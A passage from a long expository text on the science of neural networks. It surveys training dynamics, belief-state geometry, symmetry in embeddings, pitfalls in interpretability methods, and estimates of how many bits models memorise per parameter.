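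During training, the network moves towards this limit. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained three architectures on small photographs, using the whole data set for every step. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered there or just above while the loss continued to fall. For a learning rate of 0.01, for example, it hovered near 200. This regime is called the edge of stability.

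A parabola's curvature never changes, so it can't explain why training doesn't blow up. A slightly richer landscape can. Let s be a second weight, and let the loss be

½sx² − cs

where c is a small positive number. The slope in the direction of s is ½x² − c. While x is small, training raises s. Once s passes 2/η, the swings in x grow, and when x² exceeds 2c they start pushing s back down. The swings that would have wrecked training therefore move the network to flatter ground. Damian and colleagues (2022) worked out this feedback for more general landscapes, using third derivatives of the loss.

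Theorists can derive the value of 2/η and explain why the sharpness stays near it. They understand less about why the sharpness rises, and have proved that it does only for deep linear networks (networks without the nonlinear functions). The theory is also incomplete for training that uses small batches of data and rules that adapt the step size, which is how language models are trained.

### Exact laws about the weights

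The edge of stability describes the landscape around the weights. Some laws describe the weights themselves. Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is abx. The loss depends only on the product ab. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to this product, then for infinitely small steps

da/dt = −bg and db/dt = −ag

so the rate of change of a² − b² is −2abg + 2abg = 0. However much training changes the two weights, the difference between their squares stays the same. If they start at 2 and 1, the difference is 3. Suppose the task requires a product of 6. Infinitely many pairs would do, but training has to end at about 2.77 and 2.16, since no other positive pair with that product keeps the difference at 3.

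Simon and colleagues report that similar laws hold between the layers of larger linear networks, and that theorists have derived other laws from the symmetries of nonlinear networks. Real training steps are finite, so they break the laws slightly, in ways theorists can predict. The laws determine which of many equivalent sets of weights training reaches, but we can't tell from them what any of the weights are for.

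Neural collapse is a law about activations. Near the end of training, an image classifier's last hidden layer gives nearly the same activations for all pictures of one class, and the averages for the different classes lie as far apart as possible. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. Theorists have derived this arrangement for a common type of loss with a little weight decay. The triangle is the same whether the classes are cats, cars and boats or three kinds of mushroom, so a law that describes the content of what a network has learned would have to take the data into account.

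### Calculating a shape and then finding it

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used data from sources that they knew completely. One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or a 1 chosen at random each time. The source has three hidden states, according to which of the three comes next. Someone who reads the sequence from a random starting point doesn't know the state, but can assign a probability to each:

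| Tokens read so far | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Next is R | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities together are the belief state. They add up to 1, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. The last two rows give the same odds for the next token, but a good predictor has to distinguish them. If the next token is a 0, one sequence becomes 1, 0, 0 and must continue with a 1, while the other becomes 0, 1, 0 and must continue with a 0.

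The researchers trained a small transformer on a more complicated source with three states and three tokens, for which the belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They then looked for a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream on which each activation fell where the theory placed its belief state. The fractal appeared, even when they found the plane with 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals from just any data.

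A second source had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same odds for the next token. The predicted arrangement appeared in all the layers together, but not in any single layer. Distances between activations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore kept distinctions that didn't affect the odds for the next token but did affect the odds for later ones.

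The researchers calculated a very specific prediction from the source rather than from the network, but only part of it follows from theory. The theory shows which information an ideal predictor must keep, but not that a network has to store it in a flat slice. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the second task perfectly without storing the belief states this way. Researchers have only observed that trained networks do store them this way. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same kind of result for three types of recurrent network, which read one token at a time and have no attention, so the pattern isn't limited to transformers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes how attention could build the belief states by moving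 information within the triangle.

### From three states to a language model

The sources in these experiments had three to five states and two or three tokens. A source of natural language would need more states than a residual stream has dimensions, so Shai and colleagues concluded that a language model could store its belief state only in compressed form.

A model can compress its representation by tracking independent things separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built a source from five smaller ones, each with three dimensions, and combined their outputs into a single token. Nothing in the tokens revealed the five parts. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each part separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. The transformers ended up using close to 10 dimensions, even when they had ample room for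 242. With 20 such parts, tracking every combination would take about 3.5 billion dimensions, while tracking each part separately would take 40.

When the parts were not quite independent, describing each one separately lost some information. The networks still began with separate descriptions and added dimensions only later, as training continued to reward better predictions. This is a reason to hope that large models have parts we could describe one at a time, but the networks' data was built from distinct parts.

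Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, applied the test to six open language models with up to 9 billion weights. Without further training, the models were given sequences of 20,000 letters (F, Q or V) from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them new, and had to infer the source from the sequence. Their predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a weighted combination of activations at the best layer reproduced the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, while controls with shuffled or random beliefs scored close to zero.

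The researchers also replaced the activation component for the current belief with the component for another belief at the last ten positions. When they did this in the final third of the layers, the models' predictions changed to fit the inserted belief. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

This extends the result to models not trained on such sources. However, Balcells and colleagues chose sources that were fairly predictable and had distinctive shapes. A belief state also includes the odds for the next token, and it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief state affects predictions of later tokens. Long strings of F, Q and V are also very different from ordinary text, for which nobody can calculate the right belief states.

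*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for triangles and similar shapes among the features of sparse autoencoders without starting from a known source. Five groups of features, and none in the control, passed a test of whether positions inside the shape held information that no single feature did. Nobody has confirmed that these shapes represent beliefs.

### Circles from word counts

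Nobody can write down the source of English, but anyone can count words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often pairs of words occur near each other. They derive their results for word embedding models, which are much simpler than language models and give each word a single vector. The dot product of two vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the results) comes close to a score for the pair,

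log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words and Pᵢⱼ is how often they occur together. The score is positive if they meet more often than chance would produce.

Suppose each season has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons before and after it, and −1 with the opposite season. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products. They place the seasons on a circle in calendar order, although the scores came only from counting. The circle appears because each score depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Each row of the score table is therefore the row above shifted one place, like the matrix of shifted weights described earlier.

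Karkada and colleagues prove that any table like this leads to vectors made of waves. For the months, the largest wave completes one cycle a year, and smaller ones complete two, three and so on. Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve with ripples. They found both shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models, and both closely matched the calculated curves.

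The months still formed a circle in vectors of moderate length after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months from the text. They explain that many other words vary with the time of year, as words for weather and holidays presumably do, and that these words place each month in the right part of the circle. The arrangement is therefore a property of a large part of the vocabulary.

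For word embeddings, this is a derived law with a condition that anyone can check by counting. The proof doesn't cover language models, so for them it is a successful prediction. It also describes how concepts are arranged in a model, not how the model uses them, although a circle of months would be useful for working out which month comes five months after November.

Later work extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) applies it to musical chords. If transposing or inverting all the chords leaves their statistics unchanged, the circle of fifths, which musicians use to arrange keys, should appear in the embeddings.

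The strength of a pattern can also determine when a network learns it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) studies a simplified model in which the time to learn a component is inversely proportional to its strength in the data. The model therefore learns broad distinctions, which are stronger, before fine ones.

### Will there be a mechanics of learning?

Simon and colleagues see results like these as the start of a theory they call learning mechanics. It would describe how gradients move a network through the space of possible weights, as mechanics describes how forces move objects through space. One of their five kinds of evidence is simple empirical laws, which include scaling laws and the edge of stability. Much of the rest comes from cases that theorists can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks.

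Another kind of evidence comes from infinite limits, which simplify a network as an ideal gas simplifies a real one. As a layer becomes infinitely wide, the scale of the last layer's weights can determine whether training produces any new internal organisation. If these weights shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, each weight barely moves in training and the hidden activations stay as they were at the random start. The outputs can still become accurate, because many tiny changes add up. If the weights shrink in inverse proportion to the width, the hidden layers change and can learn features.

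Research on training settings has had the most practical success. With the right scaling, the best learning rate stays nearly the same as a network gets wider, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one. Different architectures and data sets also often lead to similar results.

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to the physics of deep learning, interpretability to its biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to its psychology. A theory of training could show when common assumptions in interpretability hold, such as the assumption that features are directions. Interpretability research provides phenomena for such a theory to explain, such as the waves that networks use for modular addition.

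Simon and colleagues also answer sceptics who object that decades of work have produced no such theory. They reply that modern networks are recent and easy to experiment on, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. They admit that a full account of large language models is a long way off, but argue that theories of small pieces are already useful. Some people say the field needs a theory of data instead, but they think it needs both. Others suggest that AI will solve the problem first, but Simon and colleagues expect human experts to stay involved, and consider a theory that people can follow valuable for overseeing AI.

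The most important objection to such a theory is that it will miss what people want to know about a model. Simon and colleagues largely accept this, since they expect learning mechanics to describe coarse averages and to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. The examples of belief states and word counts suggest a way to address this, because in both cases general mathematics applies to data that supplies the meaning.

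The existing theory also consists largely of separate models. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) shows that 17 solvable models are special cases of a single one, and derives from it a law for how the loss falls over time. This makes the theory more unified, but it does not yet explain a working language model.

### Counting the weights that matter

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, pursues a similar goal with different tools. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient, measures how much freedom the weights have near a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

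V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ

As ε gets small, the volume of weight settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ (sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor), where λ is the learning coefficient. If the loss is w² for a single weight, w can be anywhere between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, w can be anywhere within the fourth root of ε on either side of zero, so λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller cuts the first range by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. Stating the weight to the required precision therefore takes 6.6 more bits in the first case and 3.3 more in the second. A low coefficient means that a short description of the weights is good enough, even if there are many of them.

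*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to the toy model of superposition. With two hidden numbers, the gradient is zero when the features form certain regular polygons, such as the pentagon described earlier. During training, networks moved between such arrangements in steps, from high loss and a low coefficient to low loss and a higher coefficient. This links a measured number, the coefficient, to a visible change in internal structure.

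A common criticism is that the theory describes a Bayesian learner, which considers all possible weights and favours those that fit the data, whereas gradient descent follows a single path. The two agreed in the toy model but may not agree elsewhere. Two quite different mechanisms can also have the same coefficient.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

A law about internal structure should hold for more than one network. Different networks that behave alike are fairly easy to find. For example, Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

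Agreement between single neurons is much rarer. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five models that differed only in their random initialisation. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs, and those neurons usually had a clear meaning. This is a strict test, though, because two networks can hold the same information but divide it differently among their neurons, as the two small networks computed by hand did.

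Huh and colleagues (2024) compared whole layers, including layers from models that handle different kinds of data. According to Simon and colleagues, Huh's team found that better language models have activations more similar to those of vision models. The team's Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. The idea is attractive because the structure would then come from the world and not from any particular network.

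But comparing networks requires a measure of similarity, since their activations have no common axes. One measure is whether the same items are nearest neighbours in both. Suppose one network puts three pictures at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another puts them at 0, 1 and 100. Each picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so they agree perfectly by this measure. They would be very different by a measure based on distances. Gröger and colleagues (2026), whom Simon and colleagues cite, found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the choice of measure. The hypothesis doesn't yet have the exact form of a law, because nobody has settled what has to converge.

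Even networks with similar representations can use them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described an alternative to the clock algorithm for modular addition. A small change to the training settings or the random start can be enough for a network to learn it. The network again puts the numbers on circles, but then averages the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

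½(sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, and later steps can recover the sum from that line. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b, through the first factor on the right. On the clock with k = 14, the midpoint for 65 + 65 is on the circle, while the midpoint for 50 + 80 is only 63% of the way out, although both sums are 130. If the two numbers were opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint would be at the centre and this clock would give no information. The clock algorithm's scores don't depend on the difference, so researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by comparing pairs of numbers that have the same sum.

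## How can a real regularity be told from one the method supplied?

Most descriptions of trained networks are never tested as cleanly as the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition, which a test can tell apart. The method may find patterns in any network, or several incompatible descriptions may pass the same test. A flexible translation between the network and an algorithm may itself perform the algorithm's computation, and a label may fit only the examples that suggested it.

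### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis did not correct for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on a dead brain will give about 500 false alarms.

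*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these weak correlations, but not a pattern that is too strong to be luck and just as strong in a random network as in a trained one.

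In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for such patterns. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with three random versions: one with the weights it had before training, one with every weight redrawn at random, and one with everything redrawn except the learned word vectors. As a control, they also kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared.

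A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control with changing word vectors scored close to chance. The autoencoders also rebuilt the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's.

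A random network still receives meaningful text, and it turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can pick those out, and so find a real regularity that comes from the text and not from training. For example, one feature from a model that had never been trained activated on the word "trainers", whether it meant coaches or shoes.

The trained models still differed from the random ones in how many words activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 bits if a feature activates on only one word and 3 bits if it divides its activation equally among eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as features came to cover whole subjects, but stayed low in random models. The label scores did not reflect this difference because single-word features are easy to label.

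Other results limit this finding. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is a special case, because a useful idea such as a fork doesn't correspond to a rare symbol, whereas many ideas in language correspond to rare words. They claim only that a high average label score doesn't show that autoencoders have learned something from trained models, not that they have learned nothing.

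Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their summary reports that these autoencoders nearly matched ordinary ones on label scores (0.87 against 0.90) and were as good at editing a single fact, such as which country Paris is in (0.73 against 0.72).

But the closest matches come from a version that is only partly random. Its directions start at random and can move until their cosine with the starting direction falls to 0.8 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In the model tested, whose stream has 2,304 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any particular feature. The permitted movement can raise that to about 0.6, so this version can still learn a great deal. When the researchers froze the directions completely,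 one type of autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary version.

Their test on artificial data is more convincing, because they built the activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all common. The fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the list of features is right.

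### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Comparison with a random network can show that training produced a pattern, but not that the pattern has only one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search completely. Like the nine-weight network, their first network outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, but it has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

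The researchers first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that did the task perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as "both on" or "at least one on", and kept the combinations of readings that were consistent from layer to layer. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such combinations, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the other direction, from two candidate algorithms, searching for neurons that passed every interchange intervention. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different placements in total.

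The nine-weight network shows how this can happen. When the neuron h₁ was tested as a match for "at least one input is on", it failed six of the 16 swaps because the output was wrong, for example 2 instead of 1. But if we check only whether the output is above 0.5, as we might for a yes-or-no task, h₁ passes all 16 swaps, and so does the direction h₁ − h₂. We then have two locations for the same variable, and the test gives us no reason to prefer either.

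As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had a single algorithm with a single placement, and none had just one circuit reading.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem. The 85 circuits include the whole network, so some contain others. The task also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But a richer task doesn't eliminate the problem. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

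Nobody has shown whether language models have as many rival explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, so Méloux and colleagues consider no longer requiring a unique explanation and accepting any that lets people predict and control the network. This seems reasonable as long as the rivals make the same predictions in every case that matters. When their predictions differ for a new input or intervention, somebody has to test that case, and the rivals are useful because they show which case to test.

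### When the translation does the work

So far, researchers have matched an algorithm's variables to neurons or directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows any reversible map of that space, however nonlinear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with this freedom, any algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on any network that does the task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that no layer gives two inputs the same activations. It also assumes that every layer can lead to every output and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. They argue that real networks roughly meet these conditions.

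The result is easier to believe because the activations then identify the input, like a serial number, and an unrestricted map can use them to look up whatever value the algorithm should have. Suppose one activation has a different value for each of 100 inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the inputs yes or no, and an unrestricted map can read any of them from that activation. A single cut-off, with yes on one side and no on the other, can read only 200 of them. Finding the labels that an algorithm predicts is therefore informative with a cut-off but not with an unrestricted map, which would have found any other labels too.

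Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a sentence names two people, describes one of them giving something away, and stops where the other's name should come. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible map, this algorithm got a perfect score on Pythia models with random weights. Those models can't do the task at all, so the map must have supplied the algorithm.

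Restricting the maps makes the score somewhat more informative. With linear maps, which only rotate the axes, the score for a model with 410 million weights rose roughly as the model's own ability did and came close to perfect only after full training. But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables along directions, and some features appear not to be stored that way. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

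Another option is to test the map on cases that differ from those used to train it. The flexible map scored low when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with new names, which suggests that it had memorised names. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. A flexible map that worked on very different inputs would therefore be evidence that the regularity is real. A third option is to report the map's complexity alongside its score, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

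Even changing activations along a single direction can mislead. Suppose a layer has two activations, u and d. On normal inputs, u is 1 for questions and 0 for statements, while d is always 0. Later parts of the network read only d. If we take a statement and swap in a question's value along the direction halfway between u and d, the change of 1 is split equally and both activations become 0.5. The output changes because d is no longer 0, so the direction looks like the place where the network stores "question", even though the network never uses this route on normal inputs.

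*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raised the problem of such dormant pathways and called the result an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that sensible explanations also count as illusions under that definition, and that the examples seen in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Méloux and colleagues point out that the disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone who wants to control the output can use the direction in my example, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally produces that output.

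### A label that fits only the examples inspected

Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons and directions that seemed to have a simple meaning when judged this way but did not. This happened partly because each common collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English, so the paper recommends repeating the analysis on several collections.

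A label can be wrong in two ways. Its precision is the share of the neuron's activations that it fits, and its recall is the share of the labelled thing's appearances that activate the neuron. Here are invented counts for a neuron labelled "tennis", over 100,000 passages of text:

| | About tennis | Not about tennis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Neuron inactive | 820 | 98,980 | 99,800 |
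| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The precision is 180 out of 200, or 90%, and the recall is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. Someone who reads only the top 20 passages may well find tennis in all of them and miss both the 20 exceptions and the 820 omissions.

Automatic scoring can also miss the omissions. Korznikov and colleagues tested each label on 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. If the tennis label were tested this way, about 45 of the first 50 passages would be about tennis, and the other 50 would usually include none, because fewer than 1% of inactive passages are about tennis. The label would score about 95%, even though its recall is 18%. To measure recall, researchers have to start from the label, collecting or writing passages about tennis and counting how many activate the neuron.

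The features that represented "starts with S" but stayed at zero on "short" had a recall problem. Audits of whether a neuron has one main function, such as Cammarata's, mostly measure something like precision. High precision is enough for interpreting an active neuron, but using a neuron to detect lying, for example, requires high recall, because a detector that misses 82% of lies is of little use.

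### Description length as a common yardstick

Precision often falls as recall rises, so it helps to have a single measure that counts both kinds of error, such as description length. Suppose somebody has the 100,000 passages and needs to be told which 200 activate the neuron. With the coding used earlier for the biased coin, this takes about 2,081 bits. If they also know the label "tennis", we can code the two groups of passages separately, which takes 680 bits for those about tennis and 274 for the rest, or 954 in all.

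Suppose the narrower label "tennis scores" fits 200 passages, of which 170 activate the neuron. Its precision is slightly lower, at 85%, but its recall is also 85%, and the total falls to 516 bits. The test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages would reverse the ranking, with about 95% for "tennis" and 92.5% for "tennis scores".

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same principle to whole lists of features. To describe one token's activations, we have to say which features are active and how strongly. If k features are active out of a list of D, and each strength takes B bits, this needs at most about

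k × (B + log₂ D)

bits. For an autoencoder trained on the small version of GPT-2, k is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison slightly flatters the autoencoder, because its version of the activations accounts for only 93% of their variance. The formula also leaves out the list of directions itself, which would take about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. But the list has to be sent only once, and the saving on each token would pay for it after about 34,000 tokens.

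Minimising description length gives a way to choose how many features an autoencoder should have, which the usual training penalty doesn't provide. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that rebuilt images of handwritten digits equally well. The features were almost complete digits in the autoencoders that had many of them, and small fragments in those that had few. An intermediate number of features gave the shortest description, and these looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

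The measure can also show when splitting a feature is worthwhile. Suppose two features are each active 10% of the time, independently of each other. Coding them separately takes 0.938 bits per token. An autoencoder could instead learn three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". This would reduce the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19, so the sparsity penalty would favour the split, but the description would grow to 0.954 bits. If the two were active together 9% of the time, the split would shorten the description from 0.938 bits to about 0.6, because the "both" feature would cover most of their activity.

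Description length is good for comparing rival descriptions of the same network, but it can't replace a random control. Heap and colleagues used feature lists of the same length for the trained and random versions of each model, with 32 features active per token. If the feature strengths are recorded to the same precision, the description-length formula gives the same number of bits for both versions.

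### Five checks, in order

The checks below begin with the one that can reject a finding most cheaply.

1. Null model. Run the entire method on a system that lacks the proposed structure, and choose that system to suit the claim. A network with random weights shows whether the pattern depends on training. One that keeps the learned word vectors shows whether the pattern was already in those vectors.
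2. Held-out prediction. Fix the description, then use it to predict cases that played no part in finding it, preferably from a different source of text. The microprocessor's "Donkey Kong transistors" would probably fail this check.
3. Intervention. Change the part in question and compare the result with a prediction made beforehand, including a prediction of what should stay the same. Check that the changed activations are ones that the network produces on normal inputs, since otherwise the change may open a dormant pathway.
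4. Rival explanation. Write down another account that fits all the results so far, find a case where the two disagree, and test it.
5. Replication on another network. Train again from a different random start and look for the same structure. This is how Nanda and colleagues learned that their formula for modular addition was general but its frequencies were not. The parts themselves have to recur, because, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

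The critics' requests suggest which of these checks published work usually omits, but they don't measure how often. Heap and colleagues ask for random baselines to become routine, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists null models, estimates of uncertainty and tests for competing explanations among the neglected safeguards. Interventions, by contrast, are standard in research on circuits. Replication is rare for the largest models, since a second network costs as much to train as the first. Testing a rival explanation is probably the check that researchers skip most often, because they must think of a good alternative to their own account.

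## How short can a complete description be?

A description can pass all five checks and still cover only a small part of a network. How long a complete description must be depends partly on what the network has memorised, regardless of the method used to describe it. If a model can recall people's dates of birth, it must store them, and a complete description must list them because no general rule predicts them. It therefore helps to know how much arbitrary information a network can store.

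### How many bits fit in a weight

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured memorisation by training small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore takes 11 bits to specify, and a sequence takes 704. There is no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts the tokens better than chance must have stored something about those particular sequences. If it gives the right token a probability of one half, that token takes only 1 more bit to specify, and the model has memorised the other 10.

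The researchers added up these savings for data sets of increasing size. The total rose at first, then levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters (its weights), at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could memorise about 5,100 sequences. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorisation.

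Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used facts instead of noise. They invented up to 20 million people, chose each one's date of birth, university, employer and other details at random, and wrote short biographies in English. One person's details take about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The researchers measured the loss only on the words that carried facts, to exclude what a model learned about how biographies are usually phrased.

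Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their depth, width or architecture. At that rate, storing ten million biographies takes about 260 million parameters. With only 100 repetitions per fact, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, they could answer questions about the people in the biographies, which shows they had not just memorised the sentences.

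These constants depend on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found only about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, uses the range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from the earlier work.

### What 3.6 gigabytes does and doesn't mean

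At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If a model were full of random sequences, no law could shorten the part of its description that records them. A much shorter description that predicted all the model's outputs could replace the model in compressing the sequences, and the description and the compressed sequences together would then be shorter than the original noise. That is almost always impossible, for the same reason that a short program can't reproduce the results of a million fair coin flips.

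The figure of 3.6 gigabytes is an upper limit on what the model holds, because a real language model isn't full of noise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Models trained on more text than they could store memorised less about particular passages and got better at predicting new text. One explanation is that a model that can't store every passage separately has to reuse information across passages. The training text of Llama 3 8B takes up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the model's estimated capacity, so much of what the model learned is presumably reusable. That part might have a shorter description.

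How much factual knowledge a model stores also depends on the rest of its training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than they would have without the junk. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

However, Morris and colleagues call their 3.6-bit estimate a lower bound on capacity, because better training might fit more into the same weights. Their noise experiments also stopped at about 20 million parameters, so applying the estimate to an 8-billion-parameter model means extrapolating by a factor of 400.

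A complete description never has to be longer than the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded each weight to 8 bits with almost no loss of stored facts, and at that precision 8 billion parameters would take up 8 gigabytes. Rounding to 4 bits lost more than half the facts. Under Kolmogorov complexity, the description could also consist of the training code, data and random seed, but for Llama 3 8B this would include the 7 terabytes of training text.

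A long description can be easy to understand. A phone book has thousands of pages, but one sentence can explain how to use it. If most of a model's gigabytes were facts that it looked up in the same way, we could describe the lookup mechanism briefly and leave the facts in a table. This wouldn't work if the model had millions of different mechanisms.

### A long list of rare skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models do learn a very long list of separate things. They call each one a quantum, by analogy with Planck's chunks of energy. A quantum may be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model either has it or doesn't. Their quantisation hypothesis adds that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the frequency with which predictions need them follows a power law. The chance that a prediction needs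 the k-th quantum is proportional to

k^−(α+1)

If each missing quantum adds the same amount to the loss whenever a prediction needs it, a model with the first n quanta has an avoidable loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the others, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every quantum also takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−α. Many small, sudden improvements then add up to a smooth curve with the same form as the model term in the Chinchilla scaling law.

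Michaud and colleagues built a task where this should happen. Each input had 100 bits plus a switch that selected one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask had its own three bits, and the network had to report whether an odd number of them were on. Some subtasks were much more common than others. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data.

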